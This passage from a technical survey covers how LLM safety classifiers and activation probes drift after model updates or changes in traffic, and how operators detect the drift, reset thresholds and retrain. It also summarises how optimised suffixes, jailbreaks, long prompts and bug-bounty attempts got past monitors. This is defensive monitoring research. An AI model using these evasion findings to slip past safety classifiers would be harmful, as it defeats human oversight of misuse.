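Here Q(*a*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than *a* standard deviations above its mean. If the old mean is 0 and the old standard deviation is 1, the threshold is 2.33. After an update that changes these to 0.5 and 1.8, the threshold is 1.02 standard deviations above the new mean, so the rate is about 15% and G is about 15. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

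Shire and Kim tried this on 156 comparisons from the first batch, covering many layers of each model, and used separate harmless prompts to measure the true change. They also tried several alternatives:

| Check | Damaged probes it caught | Undamaged probes it cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated ratio G | 92% | 90% |
| Count of stored harmless prompts at or above T | 94% | 89% |
| General test for any change in the scores (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | 97% | 54% |
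| Large fall in AUROC, or a low AUROC | 2% | 100% |

"Damaged" means that the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. Counting the flagged prompts worked about as well as the formula, so an operator with a thousand stored prompts has little need for the normal approximation. The general test raised too many false alarms because scores can change a lot without moving many harmless prompts across the threshold.

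### Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts

If the rate has moved, the operator can use the same stored prompts to choose a new threshold:

1. Run the stored harmless prompts, say 1,000 of them, through the updated model and record the hidden states at the probe's layer.
2. Calculate each prompt's score with the old weights, the old constant and the old standardisation.
3. Sort the scores and set the new threshold so that at most ten prompts, or 1%, reach it.
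4. Measure the false-positive rate on other harmless prompts, to make sure that the new threshold doesn't suit only the first thousand.

The procedure works only if the operator has kept the text of the prompts, because the old scores alone are not enough. Shire and Kim tested the procedure on the nine main comparisons of the first batch. On average, the false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

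None of these steps uses a harmful prompt, so the reset can't measure how many harmful prompts the probe now catches. Even a probe that scored every prompt at random would have a false-positive rate of 1% after the reset, and its recall would also be 1%.

After the Mistral update, recall rose to 79% only because the old threshold was now far too low. With the threshold reset, recall was 35%, compared with 40% before the update. On the second collection of prompts, it was 63%, compared with 71% before. In the other comparisons, recall after the reset was close to its old value or higher. To find out whether recall has fallen, an operator also has to score labelled harmful prompts. Old prompts are enough for a first check, although they can't represent new kinds of misuse.

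The stored prompts also have to resemble what users send. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous paper under review, *The Base Case*, which found that resetting the threshold restored the rate only when the harmless prompts came from the same population as those used to set the original threshold. Even when the average rate is correct, the rate can be wrong for particular kinds of prompt. After Microsoft's Phi-3-mini was updated to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe flagged 17% more ordinary harmless prompts than before, and 2.2 times as many prompts from XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous.

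A threshold reset on a small set of prompts is unreliable. In a test with modified versions of Llama 3.1 8B, *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) used 100 harmless prompts to reset a threshold so that it would flag 5% of them. Five prompts therefore determined the threshold, and the share of new harmless prompts flagged ranged from 4% to 9%.

An operator without stored prompts might instead use unlabelled traffic and choose the threshold that flags the same share of it as before. This works only while the share of harmful prompts stays the same. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 prompts are harmful and the probe flags 14 prompts, four harmful and ten harmless. If harmful prompts rise to 50 per 1,000 and the operator still allows only 14 flags, the probe can catch at most 28% of them. When Shire and Kim raised the harmful share from 1% to 5% in this way, recall on one collection of prompts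 fell to 20–23%, and the false-positive rate fell to less than a third of its target.

### Updates that damage the ranking

Real updates sometimes lower AUROC. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested fixed probes on modified versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The probes were designed to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, or requests that a chatbot should refuse. The modifications were quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision so that it needs less memory, and fine-tuning, which trains the model further. The fine-tuning used LoRA, a method that learns a small set of additional weights.

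Quantisation did little harm. The probe's AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of the comparisons, compared with 43% after LoRA fine-tuning and 54% when Duan fine-tuned a model that was already quantised. About one in seven probes had an AUROC below 0.70 after fine-tuning. Probes for personal information got worse the most often. Across all the updates, their AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of comparisons, against 36% for harmful requests and 8% for requests to refuse. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to rewrite text containing personal information, which probably contributed.

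Shire and Kim also fine-tuned a model with LoRA and found a median fall in AUROC of about 0.009, compared with Duan's 0.037. They don't explain the difference, but the choice of layer is one likely reason. Duan pooled results from six layers, while Shire and Kim used the layer where each probe had worked best. At other layers, Shire and Kim also saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.11 after public updates.

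Another reason may be which tokens the probe reads. Duan's probes read only the last token, while Shire and Kim averaged over all tokens. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared base models with their chatbot versions on a different task, judging who wrote a text. Probes from the base model still worked on the tokens of the text, but only partly at the position where the model forms its answer. Shire and Kim's data also support this explanation. An OLMo 2 update changed AUROC by −0.048 when they read only the last position and by +0.003 when they averaged. They had also chosen the layer again, so the position may not be the whole cause.

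Duan's results also show that an operator can't assume that resetting the threshold preserves recall. Even with the threshold set exactly right for the new model, recall at a false-positive rate of 1% fell by a median of 10 percentage points for the probes that looked for harmful requests. Probes that read the chatbot's answers may degrade more than those that read prompts. In a small check of 12 comparisons, their AUROC fell by 0.08, against 0.03 for the prompt probes.

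An update usually leaves the information a probe needs intact. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Sahoo and colleagues report that toxic and harmless comments are about 20% harder to separate in a chatbot than in a base model, but their base model had 0.6 billion parameters and their chatbot 4 billion, so the difference in size may explain the result. Shire and Kim compared base models with chatbot versions of the same models and found that retrained probes did slightly better on the chatbots. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) likewise reports that new probes for judging whether a statement is true made fewer errors on the post-trained versions of OLMo 3 than on the base model.

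A developer who wants to avoid collecting new labels can try realignment. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, then fits a function that converts the new model's hidden states into the old model's. The old probe then reads the converted states. In Duan's targeted test, after realignment, each of the 111 damaged probes regained at least half of its lost AUROC or rose back above 0.70.

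That criterion does not test the threshold, which still needs checking after a realignment. When Shire and Kim tried two common ways of fitting the map on the first batch of updates, the false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine comparisons with one method and in six of nine with the other.

Realignment can also transfer a probe to a model with a different architecture. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) transferred probes for toxicity and four other concepts from Qwen2.5 7B to several other models without labels from those models. On Mistral 7B, their AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.97 depending on the concept. The method needs plenty of unlabelled text. On a larger Qwen model, average AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.87 when the number of unlabelled examples grew from about 5,000 to 76,000.

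### Which stage of training matters most

Developers turn a base model into a chatbot in several stages, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then training on preferences between answers. OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is useful for studying these stages because its developers publish the model after each one.

The first stage of post-training, supervised fine-tuning, seems to cause most of the degradation. In Shire and Kim's tests on OLMo 2, it raised the false-positive rate almost sixfold, and the two later stages changed the rate by about 5% each. The input also changed from plain text to a chat format at the first stage, so fine-tuning may not account for the whole increase. Shire and Kim describe two anonymous papers under review that tested OLMo 3. One of them, *Fighting the Drift*, found that most of the gap between old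 and retrained probes appeared after supervised fine-tuning. The other, *The Base Case*, set its thresholds for 5% false positives. It found that the probes' rankings held up after the model changed, but the thresholds no longer gave that rate. The shift was smaller when the starting model was already post-trained.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It trained probes at each training stage of two Olmo models to detect whether the model recognises that it is being tested. The weights of the probes trained after supervised fine-tuning and after each later stage pointed in almost the same direction, within about 4 degrees of one another. The base model's probe differed from them by about 44 degrees in the smaller model and 34 in the larger one. If probes for harmful content behave similarly, a probe trained after supervised fine-tuning should need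 fewer repairs than one trained on the base model.

The kind of training data matters too. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the Mistral base model for 25 steps on either general instructions or examples meant to make the model safer. The false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with the general instructions and 21 times with the safety examples. Further training didn't make either result worse. They think safety training moves the hidden states of harmless prompts towards the side that the probe treats as harmful. They ran each kind of training only once, so the exact ratios could be different in another run. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a release will have little effect on the probes because its only purpose was to improve safety.

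### Longer prompts on the same model

A probe can also fail when the model stays the same but people use it differently. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes for cyberattack requests on Gemini 2.5 Flash with prompts of up to about a million tokens, which they made by adding whole codebases to short requests.

A simple linear probe missed 14% of the harmful requests in short prompts and 99% in long ones. It missed more in long prompts because it averages scores across all tokens, so the harmless tokens outweigh the harmful ones. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 5 and every other token scores −1. If the request takes up 100 of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.9993, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt.

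One remedy is to use the highest score from any part of the prompt instead of the average over the whole prompt. But this can flag harmless prompts, because in a million tokens there are many chances for one part to score high by accident.

| How the probe combines the tokens | Harmful requests missed, short prompts | Harmful requests missed, long prompts | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
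| Plain average | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Highest-scoring single tokens | 10% | 0% | 82% |
| Highest weighted average over ten neighbouring tokens | 9% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average over all tokens, trained on long prompts too | 9% | 1% | 1.2% |

Kramár and colleagues chose the third design for further tests. They had trained it only on short prompts, and adding long ones made training require 22 times the resources. The design still missed 26% of harmful requests that developed over several turns of a conversation.

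The researchers chose all the thresholds on short prompts and report only error rates, so it isn't clear how much a different threshold would have helped the plain average. Another kind of activation classifier got worse at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones when the prompts were long, which a different threshold can't fix. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested this kind, which compares a prompt's last hidden state with those of 100 labelled examples. Its average AUROC for harmful content was 0.74 on prompts of up to 256 tokens and 0.55 on those above 1,000. Adding a separate set of longer examples for the longer prompts raised it to 0.72.

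A new release often accepts longer prompts, and users often give it longer tasks. If a developer retrains the probe on the new model using only the old, short prompts, the probe could still miss nearly everything it should flag in long ones.

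## Detecting drift in live traffic and retraining the classifier

An operator who replaces a chatbot knows when the change will happen and can test the classifier beforehand, but users change what they write without notice. To keep the classifier working, the operator therefore has to repeatedly detect shifts, decide whether they matter, collect labels, update the classifier, check that the update hasn't made anything worse, and deploy the new version.

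### Comparing old and new scores

Live traffic rarely comes with correct labels, but the classifier gives every text a score. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks whether recent scores follow a different distribution from older ones. The operator first stores reference scores from a period when the classifier worked well. For every possible score, the test then compares the share of reference texts at or below that score with the share of recent texts at or below it. Here is an invented example:

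| Score | Reference texts at or below it | Recent texts at or below it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| 0.3 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 0.5 | 92% | 80% | 12 points |
| 0.7 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The test statistic is the largest gap, here 0.20. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) set the alarm threshold by running the test on 50 streams of harmless prompts with no shift and taking the 97th percentile of the largest gaps in those streams. In one experiment with windows of 100 recent scores, the threshold was 0.292 with 100 reference scores and 0.187 with 500, because gaps that arise by chance are smaller when the reference set is larger. A gap of 0.20 would therefore raise an alarm only with the larger set.

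The test often misses shifts that affect only a small share of the traffic. If a new kind of text replaces 10% of the traffic, the true share of texts below any given score can change by at most 10 percentage points. With a window of 100 texts, a gap of that size often arises by chance. In Leong's simulations, about 20% of the texts had to change before the test raised an alarm in at least 80% of the streams.

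CUSUM, which adds up slight deviations over many texts, can detect smaller shifts. In the same simulations, it detected a change in 4% of the texts, but needed about 930 texts to do so. Its false-alarm rate is uncertain. On a mixture of harmless conversations, code and creative writing, one run gave false alarms in nearly every stream and another in about 7%, and Leong did not resolve the discrepancy.

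### Limiting false alarms over time

An operator who repeats an ordinary test often enough will eventually get a false alarm. If the checks are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 checks is 64%.

A sequential test controls the risk over the whole period instead. One kind works like a series of bets that scores have risen. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and, after each text, multiplies the money by

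1 + λ(s − m)

Here s is the text's score, m is the usual average score, and λ is the stake, which must not depend on s. With λ = 1 and m = 0.2, a score of 0.7 multiplies the money by 1.5 and a score of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.9. As long as nothing has changed, the factor averages 1, so the bets are fair. Ville's inequality then implies that an operator who raises the alarm when the money reaches 20 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm, however long the test runs. If the scores all jumped to 0.7, the alarm would come after eight texts.

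The guarantee requires the true average, but operators have to estimate it. If the estimate is slightly too low, the bets become slightly favourable and the money can grow without any shift. In Leong's simulations with streams of 500 texts, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.8% with the true average and up to 4.5% with an estimate from 500 scores. When both tests had the same 500 reference scores, the betting test took 35.7 texts on average to raise an alarm, compared with 27.5 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

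### How quickly a monitor noticed a change

Leong's main experiment used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on four classifiers: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two small models based on DeBERTa, an older type of language model. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The experiment tested each classifier on five kinds of shift with two window sizes, using 20 random repetitions of each combination, for a total of 800 runs.

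In 86.8% of the runs, the alarm came after the shift began and a matching stream without a shift raised no alarm. Every run eventually raised an alarm, so all the failures were false alarms. With a window of 100, the alarm came an average of 39.7 texts after the shift. The table gives the average delay for both window sizes combined.

| Kind of shift | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation (also DeBERTa) | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
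|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased prompts | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Singapore English | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long harmless wrapper | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Public jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Optimised suffixes | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

The suffixes are strings of tokens that an algorithm chose to lower DeBERTa's score. They were the slowest shift to detect for DeBERTa but among the fastest for the two larger guards, so an operator can't assume that a detection delay measured on one classifier holds for another.

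These delays are close to a best case because the traffic went from entirely harmless to almost entirely harmful in a single step, an extreme label shift as well as a change of wording. An alarm also didn't always mean the classifier had received harmful text. In the "long harmless wrapper" condition, the software cut each prompt after 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful part from two-thirds of the prompts before the classifier scored them.

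False alarms occurred in 2.0% to 9.5% of the 500-prompt streams without a shift, depending on the classifier. A service with a million prompts a day would process 2,000 such streams, so even the lowest rate would produce about 40 false alarms a day. When Leong set DeBERTa's threshold on one kind of harmless traffic and applied it to a mixture, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%.

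### Harmful text that scores low

A test that uses only the classifier's scores cannot detect harmful text that the classifier now scores like harmless text. Leong tested monitors on 22 prompts whose suffixes had fooled DeBERTa. A monitor of DeBERTa's own scores detected the change in 2 of 40 runs. A monitor of Llama Guard's scores on the same prompts raised an alarm in 14 of 40, because the suffixes made Llama Guard score the prompts as more dangerous. With only 22 prompts, any monitor would have had difficulty detecting the change.

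Measures that need no labels can also miss drift in ordinary comments. For DriftGuard, Xin and colleagues compared comments posted on news sites in 2017 with earlier ones, using seven measures of drift. Four need no labels: the change in the text's character sequences, the classifier's uncertainty, its average score and the share of comments it flagged. None of these reached its alarm threshold. The other three did, and all of them used human annotations. Two measured attacks on identity groups, and the third was the share of all comments that were toxic but missed. That share had risen by 1.2 percentage points, while the share of flagged comments had fallen by 0.1 points.

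Xin and colleagues conclude that monitors aimed at particular harms detect changes that a general measure misses. But on this dataset, an operator without labels would have received no alarm. The label-free monitors did better on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. A classifier trained on Wikipedia-style comments became much less certain on DynaHate, and the share of comments it flagged rose by 17 percentage points.

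A second classifier can expose some of what the first one misses. If both follow the same policy but disagree about a text, at least one is wrong, although the disagreement doesn't show which. Leong tried this on 49 attacked prompts that DeBERTa scored as safe. An alarm based on the difference between the two scores caught 37 of them with Llama Guard as the second classifier and 46 with Text-Moderation. Random suffixes of the same length set off the Llama Guard alarm in only 6 of 49 cases, so it wasn't simply reacting to gibberish.

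Agreement is weaker evidence, because both classifiers can miss the same text. In a separate test, an attacker with full access to two closely related classifiers got past both on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally scored as unsafe. Even without an attacker, two classifiers trained on similar data might miss the same new slang.

### Deciding whether a shift matters

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and 5% of the texts are harmful. It flags 13.5% of all texts. One week, the figure rises to 17%. If the error rates haven't changed, the share of harmful texts must be

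(0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 10%

This calculation is the simplest case of the label-shift correction that Lipton, Wang and Smola proposed. But a rise in the false-positive rate from 10% to 13.7% would also bring the share of flagged texts to 17%, even if the share of harmful texts stayed at 5%.

The operator can tell these explanations apart by labeling a small number of flagged texts. If twice as many texts are harmful, about 47 of every 100 flagged texts should be harmful. If false positives have increased instead, only about 24 should be. The operator may only need more reviewers in the first case, but needs a better classifier or threshold in the second.

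Finding missed texts takes much more work. On the random day of Twitter that Tonneau and colleagues studied, 0.7% of tweets were hateful. With the error rates above, only one or two of every 1,000 unflagged tweets would be hateful, so reviewers need a way to search for likely misses, plus a random sample to estimate how many the search leaves out.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches live traffic for drift at Sangfor, a Chinese security company whose guard model screens customers' chatbots. The system converts each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures its average distance from the ten most similar training examples. It keeps conversations that are further away than 99% of the training examples are from one another, then groups similar ones. The company's security team reviews each group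 of at least 30 and decides whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change or noise.

Because this search uses the meaning of the text, it can find harmful conversations that the classifier scores as safe, unless they closely resemble harmless training examples. Sangfor learned of such gaps mainly from customers, such as a bank that noticed requests for help with gambling getting through.

### Adjusting decisions before new labels arrive

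Conformal prediction lets a classifier abstain when its verdict is too uncertain. The method first calculates an error score for each of a set of labelled examples, which is 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the right label. If the target is 90%, it then finds a cut-off q that about 90% of these scores don't exceed. For a new text, it keeps every label whose error score would be at most q. If exactly one label remains, the classifier gives that verdict. Otherwise it abstains, for example by passing the text to a person. If the labelled examples and the new texts come from the same distribution, the right label is among those kept at least 90% of the time, a share called coverage.

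Weighted conformal prediction adapts the cut-off to covariate shift. It gives each old example the weight

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

so that examples resembling the new traffic count for more. The cut-off q becomes the smallest value at which the examples with error scores up to q hold about 90% of the total weight.

Suppose the labelled set has 95 short texts with error scores of up to 0.5 and five long ones with error scores of 0.9. Without weights, the cut-off is at most 0.5. If half of the new traffic is long, each long example gets a weight of 10 and each short one about 0.53. The short examples now make up only half of the total weight, so the cut-off rises to 0.9. The classifier then gives a verdict only when its confidence is above 90%.

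The weights need no new labels. Leong estimated them by training a simple model to distinguish old texts from new ones using the safety classifier's internal representations. On paraphrased prompts, coverage for DeBERTa had fallen from 91% to 39.5%, and weighting raised it to 78.5%. Weighting did almost nothing for the other three classifiers, because the simple model separated old from new texts perfectly and every old example received the same minimum weight, which made the weights useless. Compressing the representations to 32 numbers raised coverage on public jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma.

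Even the successful cases are weak evidence that the method works in practice. The method assumes that the right label for a given text stays the same and that some old examples resemble the new ones, but all of the old examples were harmless and all of the new ones were harmful. Leong also didn't measure how often the classifiers abstained, which matters because a classifier that always keeps both labels has 100% coverage without ever classifying anything.

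### Choosing and training an update

The right repair depends on what has changed:

| What changed | Kind of shift | Possible repair | New labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores moved, but the ranking is intact | Covariate | Reset the threshold, for example on stored harmless prompts | Harmful examples, to check recall |
| New wording, topics or attacks | Covariate | Retrain on new examples or add a specialised classifier | Yes |
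| Share of harmful texts | Label | Re-estimate the base rate, then adjust the threshold or the number of reviewers | A small sample of flagged texts |
| Policy | Concept | Rewrite the classifier's instructions, or relabel and retrain | Yes, at least for testing |

Xin and colleagues tested retraining the classifier with LoRA on only 800 examples. Of these, 35% were toxic comments that the classifier had scored low, 25% were similar misses involving identity groups, 25% were harmless comments that it had scored high, and 15% were comments it was uncertain about. DynaHate has no suitable identity annotations, so they filled the identity-group share with other high-priority examples.

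On DynaHate, recall rose from 0.7107 to 0.8523, but the false-positive rate also rose, from about 63% to 71% (calculated from the reported accuracy, recall and share of missed comments). The updated classifier therefore flagged most of the non-toxic comments as well as most of the toxic ones, and macro F1 hardly changed (0.533 to 0.534).

Xin and colleagues also chose the updated classifier's threshold on labelled DynaHate comments to reach a recall of 0.85, while the old classifier kept a threshold from its original data. A new threshold alone might have produced much of the gain, but they didn't test that. The results on news comments are more convincing. Recall rose from 0.845 to 0.878, and the false-positive rate stayed at about 21%.

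It isn't clear how much choosing the examples carefully helped. An update with 800 random examples, half of them toxic, raised recall on DynaHate to 0.8171. But the reported figures for that update imply that 43% of its test comments were hateful, compared with 55% for the others, so the comparison may not be fair.

### A guard retrained in production

Since April 2026, Sangfor has updated its guard model mainly with a system that uses language models to write training data. Once the security team has confirmed a new threat and supplied at least 30 examples, the language models write about 4,000 training conversations, half of them harmful.

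For a new jailbreak, such as requests in classical Chinese, the system rewrites existing harmful and harmless requests in that style. Each request keeps its original label, so the guard can't learn to treat classical Chinese as a sign of harm. For a new kind of harm, the system pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request for help with gambling with one that discourages gambling, so the guard has to judge the intent of a request and not just its topic.

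The system then tests the current guard on these examples and selects more of the kind it gets wrong. For example, if the guard labels nearly everything about a new topic harmful, the system selects more of the harmless conversations the guard flagged. Ming and colleagues found that rebalancing in the opposite direction made the updated guard worse.

An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without people taking over. Sangfor's guard, which has 1.7 billion parameters, also did better on six new threats than fixed guards with up to 9 billion, but the comparison favours it because it had trained on those threats.

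Synthetic text also brings back the problem seen with ToxiGen, whose classifiers became much better at ranking GPT-3's text than text written by people. Three language models write Sangfor's conversations, so a guard could learn their style along with the new threat. Using several models reduces this risk, but only a test on real conversations about the new threat can show whether the guard recognizes it without that style.

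### Checking for losses before redeployment

Training a classifier on a new threat can make it worse at recognising old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen3Guard on five areas of harm, one after another. The guards became worse at naming the category of harm as the researchers added areas.

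Their alternative, RouteGuard, uses a separate small classifier for each area and a router that selects which of them to run on a conversation. To cover a new threat, a developer trains one new classifier and retrains the router on a 20% sample of the data from all areas, leaving the other classifiers unchanged. This preserved performance on the old categories better than retraining a single guard, but the developer has to keep some of the old data.

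When all the training data was available at once, RouteGuard's best version was only slightly better at naming categories than the best single guard, with a macro F1 of 71.0% compared with 70.5%. The router is also a weak point, because if it classifies an unfamiliar conversation as safe, no specialised classifier checks it.

Mo and colleagues' results also show why developers need test data from outside their own collection. After training on the same data, Llama Guard 3 and the largest Qwen3Guard had almost equal F1 scores on held-back examples from the same sources (90.5% and 91.3%). On two sources left out of training, Llama Guard 3 scored 66.1% and Qwen3Guard scored 36.9%. A developer who used only the first test would have chosen Qwen3Guard for its slightly higher score.

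An updated classifier also needs a new threshold and new reference scores for its drift monitor. Without new reference scores, the monitor compares scores from two different classifiers and may raise an alarm even though the traffic hasn't changed.

### Classifiers that read the policy

When the policy changes, retraining a classifier can take thousands of new labels, but one that reads the policy as part of its prompt needs only new instructions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, receives a written policy and a text, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict.

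OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives results for a test in which each model had to apply several policies to the same text at once:

| Model | Right on every policy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b (without the extra safety training) | 32.5% |

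These figures look low partly because a single mistake makes the whole answer count as wrong. For example, a model that judged each of ten policies correctly 93% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right only 48% of the time. The results therefore don't give the error rate for any one policy.

This approach addresses concept shift, as long as someone notices that the policy needs changing and can describe the change clearly. It may also help with unfamiliar wording, but OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better. The models are too slow and expensive to run on all content. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select what its Safety Reasoner checks, so a new kind of harmful text that the small classifiers miss may never reach the stronger model.

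Operators can also add to the instructions based on users' complaints. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) developed *LiSA*, a system for guards of AI agents. In this system, a language model turns reported mistakes into written rules, such as one that allows professionals to share public information. The guard reads the relevant rules before each decision, and its weights stay the same.

A single user report may be wrong, so LiSA uses a general rule only when enough evidence supports it. It models the rule's accuracy as Beta(1 + s, 1 + c), where s and c are the numbers of cases that support and contradict the rule, including both the original reports and later feedback. Its confidence in the rule is a low percentile of this distribution. With the 10th percentile and no contradicting cases, confidence is 0.32 after one supporting case and 0.90 after 20. In simulations, LiSA still improved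 on the fixed guard when 20% of the reported labels were wrong. But it can learn only from mistakes that users report, and people who receive the harmful help they asked for have little reason to report it.

### Do stronger general models make better monitors?

A general language model is trained on far more varied text than a small classifier, so it might handle covariate shift better. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested this in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* with BELLS, a benchmark of harmful and harmless prompts, some of them inside jailbreaks. They simply asked general models whether each prompt was harmful.

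GPT-4 caught about 87% of the harmful prompts, with or without a jailbreak, and flagged 1.5% of the harmless ones. The best specialised product, NVIDIA's NeMo, which prompted an older general model, GPT-3.5, caught between 80% and 86% but flagged 19% of the harmless prompts. Another product, LLM Guard, caught about 80% of the harmful prompts inside jailbreaks but almost none of those asked directly, so it seems to have learned to recognise jailbreaks rather than harmful requests.

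Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that detecting misuse depends mainly on a model's general ability. But they tested only five specialised products in full, and some of those were designed to detect jailbreaks, not harmful requests in general.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a larger successor to the benchmark, found more mixed results across 33 systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A second model paraphrased the synthetic test examples to keep detectors from recognising the style of the model that wrote them. The best specialised classifiers and the best general models both caught 93% to 96% of ordinary harmful content, and specialised classifiers were typically about five times faster. General models were usually better at detecting jailbreaks, but two specialised systems were best at detecting instructions hidden in other content. Within a family of models,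 the more capable ones didn't consistently catch more harm, although newer or larger models had fewer false positives.

In the discussion of the BELLS team's blog post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, one reader objected that using a model to monitor itself roughly doubles the computation required. Another argued that monitors should be judged by how many very harmful requests they catch in real traffic while flagging almost no harmless ones. BELLS doesn't measure this, and a monitor that scores better on average can do much worse on this measure.

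In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B to classify requests and answers as safe or unsafe, then tested it with and without written reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning raised accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6%. But when the threshold was set so that only 1% of harmless texts were flagged, reasoning lowered recall from 40.0% to 13.8%.

The loss comes from overconfidence. In one example, a user asks for a YouTube script about making money with AI tools. Before reasoning, the model gives a 9% probability that the request is unsafe. After it writes that such videos could attract people vulnerable to scams, the probability rises to 99%. If more than 1% of harmless texts score this high, keeping false positives at or below 1% requires an even higher threshold, and the classifier misses every harmful text that scores below it.

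Averaging the scores produced with and without reasoning may help. Chegini and colleagues tried this on a different task, detecting answers that a source document didn't support. At the same false-positive rate, recall was 58.0% with the averaged scores, 51.8% without reasoning and 39.2% with reasoning. They did not report results for averaging in safety classification. All the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the loss from reasoning may be smaller in current frontier models.

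A reasoning model used in place of a classifier can also fail by running out of tokens before it answers. Leong asked three such models, including OpenAI's o3, for a safety score but limited each answer to 16 tokens. The models used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned no valid score for any of the 100 prompts. Software that treats an empty answer as "safe" would let all 100 through without raising an error.

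## How AI laboratories carry output classifiers from one release to the next

A laboratory that releases a new chatbot has to decide whether to keep the old one's classifiers, reset their thresholds, retrain them or replace them. Anthropic has combined several of these approaches. For Claude Fable 5, it extended its existing classifiers to more subjects and made them stricter than on its other models. It has also added a monitor that uses the new model itself.

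### Classifiers built from written rules

Anthropic calls its main filters Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a set of plain-language rules on which content to allow or restrict. Anthropic prompts language models with these rules to write example texts, then trains classifiers on the examples. The classifiers check users' requests and the chatbot's answers in real time and block harmful ones. Anthropic says it makes them by prompting or fine-tuning Claude models and can run several at once, each to detect a different kind of harm.

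This design makes concept shift fairly easy to handle, because Anthropic can rewrite the rules and generate new examples. It helps less with covariate shift, because a classifier that reads answers still receives text from a different model when the chatbot changes. A classifier that reads only requests doesn't depend on the chatbot's style, although people may ask a more capable chatbot for different things.

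Every extra classifier also adds false positives. If four classifiers each flag 0.5% of harmless conversations and their errors are independent, together they flag about 2%.

Running large classifiers on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so researchers at Anthropic also studied a two-stage design. A first filter that needs little compute lets through inputs that are almost certainly safe, and a stronger model examines the rest. If the first filter catches 95% of harmful inputs and the stronger model catches 90% of those, the pair catches 85.5%. As with OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, a shift that weakens the first filter therefore weakens the whole system.

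### Old test results for a new system

Anthropic first released models protected by these classifiers in May 2025, to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some of the evidence in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) came from earlier versions of the classifiers. In a public challenge, participants tried to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and their average was 50 hours.

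Anthropic warned that the released system might be less robust than these results imply, because it used smaller classifiers and aimed for a lower false-positive rate. Aiming for a lower false-positive rate reduces recall even if the smaller classifiers rank texts as well as the larger ones.

Anthropic therefore also had its own teams and outside partners test the versions it planned to release. They found that the classifiers substantially increased the time and skill needed to get harmful information. Testing continued through a bug bounty, which offered $1,500 to $26,000 for ways around the classifiers. Anthropic also planned to run its slower monitoring classifiers on the bounty participants' conversations. This is a convenient way to measure recall, because Anthropic already knows these people are trying to get past the filter.

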